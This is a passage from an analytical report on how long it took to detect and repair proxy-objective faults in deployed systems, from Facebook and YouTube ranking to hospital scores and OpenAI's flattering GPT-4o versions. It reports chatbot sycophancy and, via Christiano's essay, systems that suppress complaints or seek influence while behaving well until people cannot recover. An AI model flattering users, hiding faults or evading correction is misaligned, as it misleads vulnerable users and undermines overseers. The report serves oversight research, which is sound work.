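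Nearly everyone who made a diagnosis had data on both the proxy and the outcome, or something close to it. People with less data reached weaker conclusions. Chaslot had only YouTube's recommendations, and his results couldn't separate watch time from the other signals. Rotterdam's reporters had the model and its training files but no record of fraud among people the city had never investigated. Nobody has the outcomes for COMPAS, the only case without a diagnosis.

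However, having the data did not help anyone find the problem quickly. Optum had records of race and illness for millions of people but did not use them to check the score until academics contacted it. OpenAI had users' conversations but had no test for flattery.

YouTube had to create some of its outcome data by surveying viewers, which it could have done in 2012. Jim McFadden, an engineer there, had noticed that after a very good video "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". YouTube was asking nearly 10% of users which videos they enjoyed. Arab News reported in 2017 that a signal built on viewer surveys had been running since that January, slightly later than the 2016 date YouTube has given.

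### Revenue and the speed of repair

Revenue explains little about detection. Where the proxy brought in money, detection took from a few days to six years. Rotterdam's model and Epic's score earned nothing directly from their proxies, and detection took from about three years to more than six. If companies overlook profitable faults, the cases that brought in money should have the longer lags.

Revenue has more to do with how quickly owners repaired a known fault. Zuckerberg had presented the 2018 ranking change as a sacrifice, but an internal research note from November 2019, described by Metz, found that it had increased Facebook's revenue and daily users. Managers then judged proposed repairs by how much they would lower the score.

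YouTube set a company-wide goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016. *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (Daily Herald, 2019), a Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than 20 current and recent employees, reports that managers put off acting on staff warnings for fear of reducing engagement.

YouTube disputes that harmful videos were profitable. It says that many advertisers avoid borderline content, so each such video watched is "a lost opportunity to monetize". It had also seen watch time rise slightly after it demoted tabloid videos. Both accounts could be true, because managers were working towards hours watched, not advertising sales. Around early 2018, an employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming.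 A manager with an engagement target would have been reluctant to demote those videos even if they earned little.

The Facebook angry emoji case supports the same conclusion, since the drop in activity that executives had feared never came. The owners in these cases may have been protecting a measure more than the money it represented.

Several cases don't fit even this weaker claim. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days, although users had come back to it more often in tests. YouTube accepted a 20% fall in views when it stopped optimizing for clicks, though it expected longer viewing to bring in more advertising. Optum and Epic were slow to correct their scores, although the proxies did little for their revenue. This was partly because they sell to hospitals, which have to adopt a fix before it helps any patient.

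### What each kind of detector could see

Users noticed the problems that one person could judge from a single answer or feed, such as absurd praise or too many goblins. They could not see the weights or what the system did to other people.

Users' attempts to object could even make the fault worse. When a Facebook user asked for a dislike button, Zuckerberg replied that people could use the angry face. According to a news article reproduced by Canal Meio, a Facebook researcher noted in a December 2019 report that the ranking still counted an angry face as four likes. Anyone who took Zuckerberg's advice would therefore have seen more of what they disliked.

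Publishers and political parties could see how their own posts performed, but their complaints conflicted. Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to object to the ranking changes. Brad Parscale, who had run digital strategy for Donald Trump's campaign, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos. A few months later Peretti complained that the ranking favoured divisive posts. Both men had something to gain, and Facebook needed its own data to find out which of them was right.

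Staff gave some of the earliest warnings. In late 2017, before Facebook launched its new score, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would favour controversial posts. A post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, the employee wrote, while "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would draw angry emojis and spread much further. Colleagues replied that this was possible, and that the company was working hard not to promote "engagement bait". Nobody had data yet, but the employee's guess was largely correct.

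Staff could read the formula and the logs, but they could not directly see how outsiders were adapting to the formula. The Facebook data scientist who proposed limiting deep reshares in April 2019 relied partly on what political operatives and publishers had told the company.

Some staff also had reasons not to look for problems. An unnamed former YouTube executive told Bloomberg that company lawyers had verbally advised employees outside the moderation teams not to search for questionable videos, because knowing about them weakened YouTube's legal position. The claim rests on that one person. Engineers often didn't choose the objective themselves. At a conference in March 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, who co-wrote YouTube's paper on its recommendation system, how engineers decide what to aim for. He answered that "Product tells us that we want to increase this metric".

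Academics diagnosed the problems with the cost score and Epic's score, and gave the clearest account of the problem with arrests. Their advantage in the two hospital cases was an independent measure of the outcome, taken from hospital records. Both diagnoses came about three years or more after the scores went into use, because researchers had to wait for a system to spread and then find a hospital willing to share its data. They also couldn't see a company's internal debates or, without its cooperation, run experiments on a live system, which is partly why outside researchers still disagree about YouTube.

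The auditors' findings depended on what they were asked to check. Rotterdam's auditors looked broadly at how the city used its algorithm, saw a risk of bias, and prompted a pause without measuring anything. The evaluators of COMPAS in Florida and New York, and the actuaries who tested Optum's software, had better data but compared each score only with its own proxy.

Journalists produced their own evidence in two cases, Broward County and Rotterdam, where public bodies had to answer records requests. With companies, they depended on insiders. Haugen provided documents from Facebook, and anonymous employees were sources for YouTube and much of the OpenAI reporting. Without these insiders, reporters could not have learned Facebook's point weights, or that OpenAI's staff had a Slack channel about flattery before the April release. Journalists did more to publicize faults than to diagnose them,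 though the threat of publicity may have led some owners to act sooner.

No regulator found any of the ten faults first, though several acted on what others had found.

### Late discovery and late repair

For the cost score, Epic's score, COMPAS and Rotterdam's model, most of the delay came before anyone had evidence of the fault. There is no record that an owner understood the fault and did nothing. Epic may be an exception, since it says it began work on a new version four months before the Michigan paper. Rotterdam acted before it had diagnosed the fault.

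Facebook's case is different because its staff knew about the problem early but the company fixed it late. For example, in January 2020, two months after an internal study had tied some emoji reactions to toxic posts, Facebook lowered the weight of every reaction equally. When a researcher asked why, a colleague explained that the company was wary of "imposing judgement on different emotions' values". Facebook did not cut the angry face's weight to zero until September, ten months after the study and almost three years after the employee's question.

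Changing a weight takes little work, so most of Facebook's earlier delay was in deciding to do it. The company had given live video a weight as high as 600 to encourage people to use it, and an internal document blamed this for the rapid spread of several poor-quality videos. Immediately after the Capitol riot, Facebook capped the weight at 60, according to Merrill and Oremus.

YouTube's delay over borderline videos looks similar. Before leaving Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube keep videos "close to the line" of breaking its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube's head of policy turned the proposal down. In January 2019, at least two years later, YouTube adopted nearly the same policy. It may have spent some of that time training human raters and a model to recognize such videos, but it could have started that work in 2016.

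A YouTube spokeswoman rejected the idea that the company put engagement first. She said that in late 2016 it had added to its ranking a measure of "social responsibility" that took account of shares, likes and dislikes. Those signals are a weak defence against conspiracy videos, because fans of the videos like and share them.

The March version of GPT-4o falls somewhere in between. OpenAI spent some of the time before the new default model arrived in August on the repair. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in June Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI then let paying customers keep the old model for another six months by choice, not because of a technical delay.

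Insiders sometimes stopped a bad measure before it was deployed. In 2017 YouTube planned to pay video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, whether or not advertisements ran. The plan would have rewarded videos that outrage made popular. Coders had worked on it for at least a year when Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, turned it down that October, partly because he thought it could make filter bubbles worse, according to two people familiar with the exchange. Another person said the company dropped it because it would have overcomplicated payments. This case is not in the table because there is no lag to measure.

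### What ten rows can support

Three of the seven cases come from OpenAI and two from YouTube, so a habit of one company can look like a general pattern. In all four scoring systems, the people affected could see little of the output and there was no visible change to notice, so these cases can't show which factor mattered more.

Pairs of cases from the same company, such as the two GPT-4o versions, are more informative because they differ in fewer ways. YouTube's two proxies differ mainly in whether the company could find the fault in its own logs.

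The seven cases are more useful for disproving general claims than for estimating how often something happens. Optum's score refutes the idea that an owner with the right data will find the fault, and the April version of GPT-4o shows that a company will sometimes give up a higher rate of returning users within days. The cases are not a random sample, because people investigated and wrote about these systems partly because something had gone visibly wrong.

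An average lag would be misleading. The cost score's detection lag is between 86 and 216 months, depending on the evidence used for its start date. That 130-month range is longer than the detection lag of any other diagnosed case, so the average would depend mostly on a guess about when a software company first sold a product for a particular use. COMPAS has no diagnosis, so the average would also have to leave out what may be the second-longest delay of the seven.

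## How far the record supports correcting objectives after release

OpenAI calls its version of post-deployment correction iterative deployment, and explains its reasoning in a March 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, each release is a chance to learn how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

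In its post on flattery two months later, OpenAI wrote that its tests won't catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot problems", especially subtle ones such as a change of tone. Gradual release also gives people time to adapt and limits how many of them a fault can reach. OpenAI says it may confine riskier systems to controlled settings or trusted users, or release tools an AI has developed without releasing the AI.

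Some of the record supports correcting objectives after release. Users spotted the flattery in the April version of GPT-4o within a day, and no test at OpenAI had looked for it. Amsterdam's three-month pilot on real welfare applications exposed a bias that tests on old files had missed. Real use revealed much less about the scores that hospitals, courts and welfare offices applied to people. Those systems ran for years, and the evidence against them came from outsiders who obtained the records, if it came at all.

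Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the post for a different reason. He argued that it tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Less than two months later, OpenAI released the April version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. A company that demands firm evidence before it delays a launch will usually overrule such doubts, because firm evidence of a new fault tends to come from people using the model.

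### Two arguments that correction comes too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early on, a society can easily change a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). A later legal paper, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build other things around it, which also makes it harder to change.

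Software can be quick to correct, and OpenAI replaced a model for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. Facebook's 2018 score was harder to correct because, by the time the company's researchers understood it, the company had set goals by it, and publishers and political parties had adapted to it. Epic had a better sepsis model in 2022, but three years later more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

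Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma still allow release. They include choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available and making a system less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma and skip these remedies. OpenAI could withdraw the April version quickly because it had an earlier one to go back to. A hospital that relies on one vendor for both its records and its sepsis alerts has fewer options.

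Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more pessimistic in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and that machine learning makes it much more powerful, but that it does little for goals that are hard to measure. An AI can learn by experiment how to persuade someone, but not how to help that person find out what is true. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime.

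Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from what people care about. He expects repairs to work at first, as people recognize the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But he expects the systems to eventually become too complicated for people to reason about unaided, so people will hand repairs to other systems that also pursue something measurable. At that point, a system's best way to reduce complaints may be to suppress them. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

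The seven cases are evidence only about the early stage, when repairs still work, and most of the repairs in them did work. People also noticed the recent problems with OpenAI's systems far sooner than those with the older scoring systems, but chatbots and hospital scores are too different for this to show a trend.

Flattery is the closest case in the record to Christiano's mechanism, because the people it affected most were the least likely to complain. Optimizing the proxy therefore weakened one way of detecting the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. Other ways survived, including scrutiny by OpenAI's staff, psychiatrists and reporters, none of whom depended on the chatbot's approval. Christiano and the defenders of iterative deployment disagree largely about whether such independent judges can keep up as systems become more capable.

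### A simple model of the harm

The cost of finding a fault late depends on how many people it reaches and how much it hurts them. If a fault does $h$ units of harm per user per day, the system has $U$ users, and $L_d$ and $L_c$ are the detection and correction lags in days, the harm before correction is

$$H = h \times U \times (L_d + L_c)$$

The next table compares two systems, and all its numbers are invented. One is a chatbot that flatters people so crudely that they notice, and the other is a hospital score that misses patients who never learn it exists. In both, the fault causes one bad outcome a day for every 10,000 users.

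| | Visible fault (chatbot) | Hidden fault (hospital score) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
| Bad outcomes per day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Detection lag | 5 days | 1,500 days |
| Correction lag | 2 days | 500 days |
| Bad outcomes before correction | 70,000 | 200,000 |

The hospital score has a hundredth as many users but causes almost three times as much harm. Fixing it on the day of diagnosis would prevent 50,000 bad outcomes, while halving the detection lag would prevent 75,000.

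The model also shows that a staged release limits the harm only if the trial lasts longer than the detection lag. Suppose each owner first runs the system for two weeks on 1% of its users. The chatbot's fault shows up on day five, the company withdraws it on day seven, and the total is 700 bad outcomes instead of 70,000. The hospital's trial ends long before anyone would notice a fault. The hospital then uses the score for everyone, which causes about 199,000 bad outcomes, almost as many as without the trial.

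Even the chatbot result is optimistic, because it assumes the people running the trial look for the fault. OpenAI first tried the April version on a small number of users, who liked it, and the company counted that as success.

Defenders of early release could fairly object that the formula leaves out benefits. If the chatbot also prevents two bad outcomes for every one it causes, people are better off with it even while the fault lasts, and a long delay for testing would hurt them. This argument is strong for a new product that does something nothing else does, but weaker for an update, because users still have the previous version. OpenAI's users would have lost little if the company had kept them on the March model for another month while it checked the testers' doubts.

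### Where the model fails

The formula treats harms as reversible, but some are permanent. Three people died after mental health crises that the New York Times linked to conversations with ChatGPT, and a patient whose sepsis goes untreated may die within days. Even a quick correction cannot reverse such harms. If a single failure could do irreversible damage on a large scale, the lag is irrelevant, and only checks before release are useful.

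Christiano discusses such a failure in the second half of his essay, where systems that seek influence behave well until people can no longer recover from a breakdown. He adds that catching every small failure early might leave people without a warning serious enough to make them act. None of the seven cases resembles this, so they provide no evidence about how well correction after release would handle it.

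The formula also treats the harm per user as constant. At Facebook it probably grew, as publishers and parties learned what the score rewarded. If the harm starts at zero and rises steadily by $a$ per user per day, then over a total lag of $T$ days

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,U\,T^2$$

Doubling the lag then quadruples the harm, so early detection is worth more than the simple version suggests.

A fault can also persist in later models after it is corrected. The creature metaphors in the output of OpenAI's models carried over into GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Suppose the invented chatbot's next model inherits the flattery at a fifth of the original rate and stays in use for seven weeks. At 2,000 bad outcomes a day, it causes 98,000, more than the 70,000 before the original fix. Harm should be counted until no model in use has the fault, and an owner can't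 know when that is without testing each new model for it.

The formula also leaves out other organizations' systems. After the 2019 study of Optum's score, competitors went on selling products that predicted cost in much the same way. A diagnosis can shorten the lags of similar products only if their owners hear about it and act, so the disclosure lag also matters, even though the formula omits it.

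### Checking against something other than the proxy

An owner can shorten the detection lag most directly by regularly checking the system against an outcome not used to train it. This would have caught the problem with Optum's score years earlier, since the company already had the records. Hospitals using Epic's score could have run the Michigan test in 2018 or 2019 if Epic had supplied a clinical definition of sepsis and the tools to apply it.

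Rotterdam had no outcome data for people it had never investigated. It could have collected some by investigating a random sample of recipients. In an invented example, the city picks 500 of its 30,000 recipients at random and finds violations among 50 of them. The estimated violation rate is then 10%, accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points, and the city can check whether the model would have ranked those 50 people highest. However, this subjects people to an intrusive investigation with no reason to suspect them. No comparable check exists for COMPAS, because a random sample of defendants would not reveal unsolved crimes.

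### Keeping some users on the old version

Companies can also keep a group of users on an older version for months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that ordinary experiments, which last between three days and three months, are usually long enough to tell whether a change helps or hurts. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts also said that results are more likely to reverse in the long run for changes to content quality, the kind at issue in the Facebook and YouTube cases.

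Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality rules, such as those against clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on an earlier workshop. The rules had seemed to reduce activity but eventually increased it. The first results date from 2019, so the two-year result can't have arrived before late 2020, too late to inform the April 2020 discussion in which Zuckerberg resisted extending a repair that might lower the score.

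A comparison group helps only if the company measures its real objective and acts on the result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 internal Facebook document about a survey of 100,000 people. The survey compared users under the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had stayed on the old one for six months, and general well-being did not differ. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), so any gain was tiny. Facebook had publicly justified the ranking by its effect on well-being, but it kept the ranking anyway.

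This result doesn't change the date of Facebook's diagnosis, because it showed neither a benefit nor a harm. Like the 2020 election experiments, it couldn't have shown whether publishers and parties had adapted to the score.

Long comparisons would probably have helped most with YouTube's watch time and the March version of GPT-4o. Starting in 2012, YouTube could have ranked some viewers' videos by survey answers and compared the results over several years. OpenAI could have left a few users on the original GPT-4o and measured how often each version endorsed bad ideas, which would have exposed a slow drift. The people in the comparison group would have gone without later improvements, and engineers would have had to maintain an old system. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

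Companies can mislead themselves when they use short-term measures in place of long-term ones. If users who are active on day seven tend to be active on day 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven then rises but no longer predicts activity on day 60.

### Tests that can stop a launch

After withdrawing the April version, OpenAI promised a sycophancy test that could block a launch. Such a test would very likely have stopped that version and perhaps the March one.

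These tests find only faults that someone has thought to look for, so they would not have caught the creature metaphors in GPT-5.1. They could have caught them in GPT-5.4, because by then a safety researcher had put "goblin" on a list. Similarly, testing each new version of Impact Pro, the hospital score, for racial bias would have worked from 2002, but only if someone had first suspected that cost was the wrong label. These tests may be most useful for stopping a known fault from coming back, including in models that inherit it.

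### Asking users what they want

An audit of Twitter shows how much outsiders can learn by asking people about their own feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 806 US users recruited over two weeks in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan and hostile the tweet was.

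The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the newest-first feed in standard deviations. A plus sign means the ranked feed had more of the quality.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
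| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the proxy. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. On average, this picked tweets that people wanted slightly more, but the political tweets it picked were ones they wanted less. An owner who checked only the average would have concluded that the proxy was working.

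The design is strong because each person serves as their own comparison and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. The results were similar when an AI model labeled the tweets instead. But the study covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show lasting effects on opinions.

Milli and colleagues re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by what that person had said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preference is therefore also a proxy, and it misses part of the objective if that objective includes understanding one's opponents.

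Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same platform, by then called X, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024 and used an AI model to label the values that posts expressed. People's stated values correlated positively with those of the accounts they followed (0.30) but slightly negatively with those the ranking promoted (−0.15), and this mismatch was larger for Democrats. Replies are a possible cause, because people also reply to posts they object to, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but Facebook's score had the same weakness when it gave 30 points to a hostile comment.

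Neither team needed the platform's permission. Outsiders could probably have run a similar audit of Facebook in 2018. The public would then have had good evidence against the ranking up to three years before Haugen's leak, though not the weights behind it. Surveys would have helped with YouTube for the same reason. They would have helped less with the March version of GPT-4o, because many people wanted the flattery, and would not have helped patients who didn't know a score existed.

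Platforms already use some of these signals. At the earlier workshop, five of seven platforms said they predicted survey answers about individual posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the real answers. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" cut views of misinformation by 12%. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Experts at the workshop said that almost everyone answers four or five on a five-point scale, and that a company can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a change it already wants to make.

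### Monitoring and incident reports

European and US lawmakers have begun to require some of this work. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare and policing, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so a welfare office or hospital may not benefit for some time. Every diagnosis in the seven cases came before August 2026, so the cases can't show whether the duties work.

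Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the 480 incidents they studied, and the owner's monitoring had found the problem in only 5.0%. The 77.1% is weak evidence about compliance, because most of the incidents happened before the duty existed, many happened outside Europe, and news stories seldom mention a company's monitoring even if it has some. A more useful figure is the 57.5% of incidents in which owners recalled, suspended or removed the system, though they mostly did so after harm and under outside pressure.

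Of the seven cases, Article 72 would most plausibly have helped with Rotterdam's fraud model, since the Act treats systems that decide access to public benefits as high-risk. But the city could have monitored the model against its own investigation files, found good agreement and kept using it. Optum and Epic also checked performance, but against the wrong measure. A monitoring duty speeds up detection only if the owner has to check the system against an outcome independent of the proxy.

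Incident reporting is even less suited to proxy gaps. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the Act's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, including death, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider then has two to 15 days to report, depending on the harm. The deadline doesn't help when the provider doesn't know its system is doing harm, as in all four scoring cases.

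California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses a narrower definition, which New York has adopted. The definition covers model theft or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer in ways that raise such risks. None of the seven cases would qualify. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Hospital admissions like those among GPT-4o users could now lead to a report there, if the company learned of them and accepted that its model was involved.

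### Access for researchers and protection for insiders

The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request internal data from the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The research has to concern risks to society in the EU, and the effects of a ranking formula plausibly qualify. This right could have shortened the detection lag for YouTube's watch time, because Chaslot could see the recommendations but couldn't separate one signal from another. At Facebook it would mainly have shortened the disclosure lag, since the company's staff made the diagnosis within 15 months. But researchers have to know what to request, and outsiders didn't know that Facebook weighted the "angry" reaction separately.

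The Act does not help people scored by hospitals, courts or welfare offices, where outsiders still depend on records requests or on a hospital willing to share its data.

Whistleblower protection would have mattered most at Facebook. Its staff had good evidence by April 2019 at the latest, but the public didn't learn of it until Haugen acted 29 months later. Safer ways to speak up might also have brought out the doubts of YouTube's staff, and the doubts OpenAI's testers had before the April 2025 release. For the cost score, COMPAS and Rotterdam's model, there is no sign that anyone inside had identified the problem and could have leaked it.

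Current whistleblower protections cover these cases poorly. California's law protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law. The EU's law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Feeds that reward arguments and chatbots that flatter users are usually legal. Haugen gave her documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, so her complaint had to concern Facebook's statements as well as its ranking.

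### Assessors inside the companies

A company can also let outside assessors work inside it, with nearly the same access as an employee and the freedom to publish what they find. How much they achieve would depend on how much the company lets them see and whether it can hold back their reports.

Such assessors might have caught both flattering versions of GPT-4o sooner. With an employee's access, they could have read the Slack discussion of sycophancy before the April release, asked why no test for it existed, and published the answer. They could also have asked in March what the company was doing about the strange emails to Altman. This assumes that their scope would have included the chatbot's personality, which assessors focused on catastrophic risks might reasonably have ignored. Assessors would probably have added little on the creature metaphors, which OpenAI's staff found and explained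 themselves.

A similar team at Facebook in 2019 could have read the November 2018 memo and published its findings, possibly more than two years before they became public. Correction might not have come much sooner, because Facebook's own researchers had already proposed repairs and needed Zuckerberg's approval to extend them.
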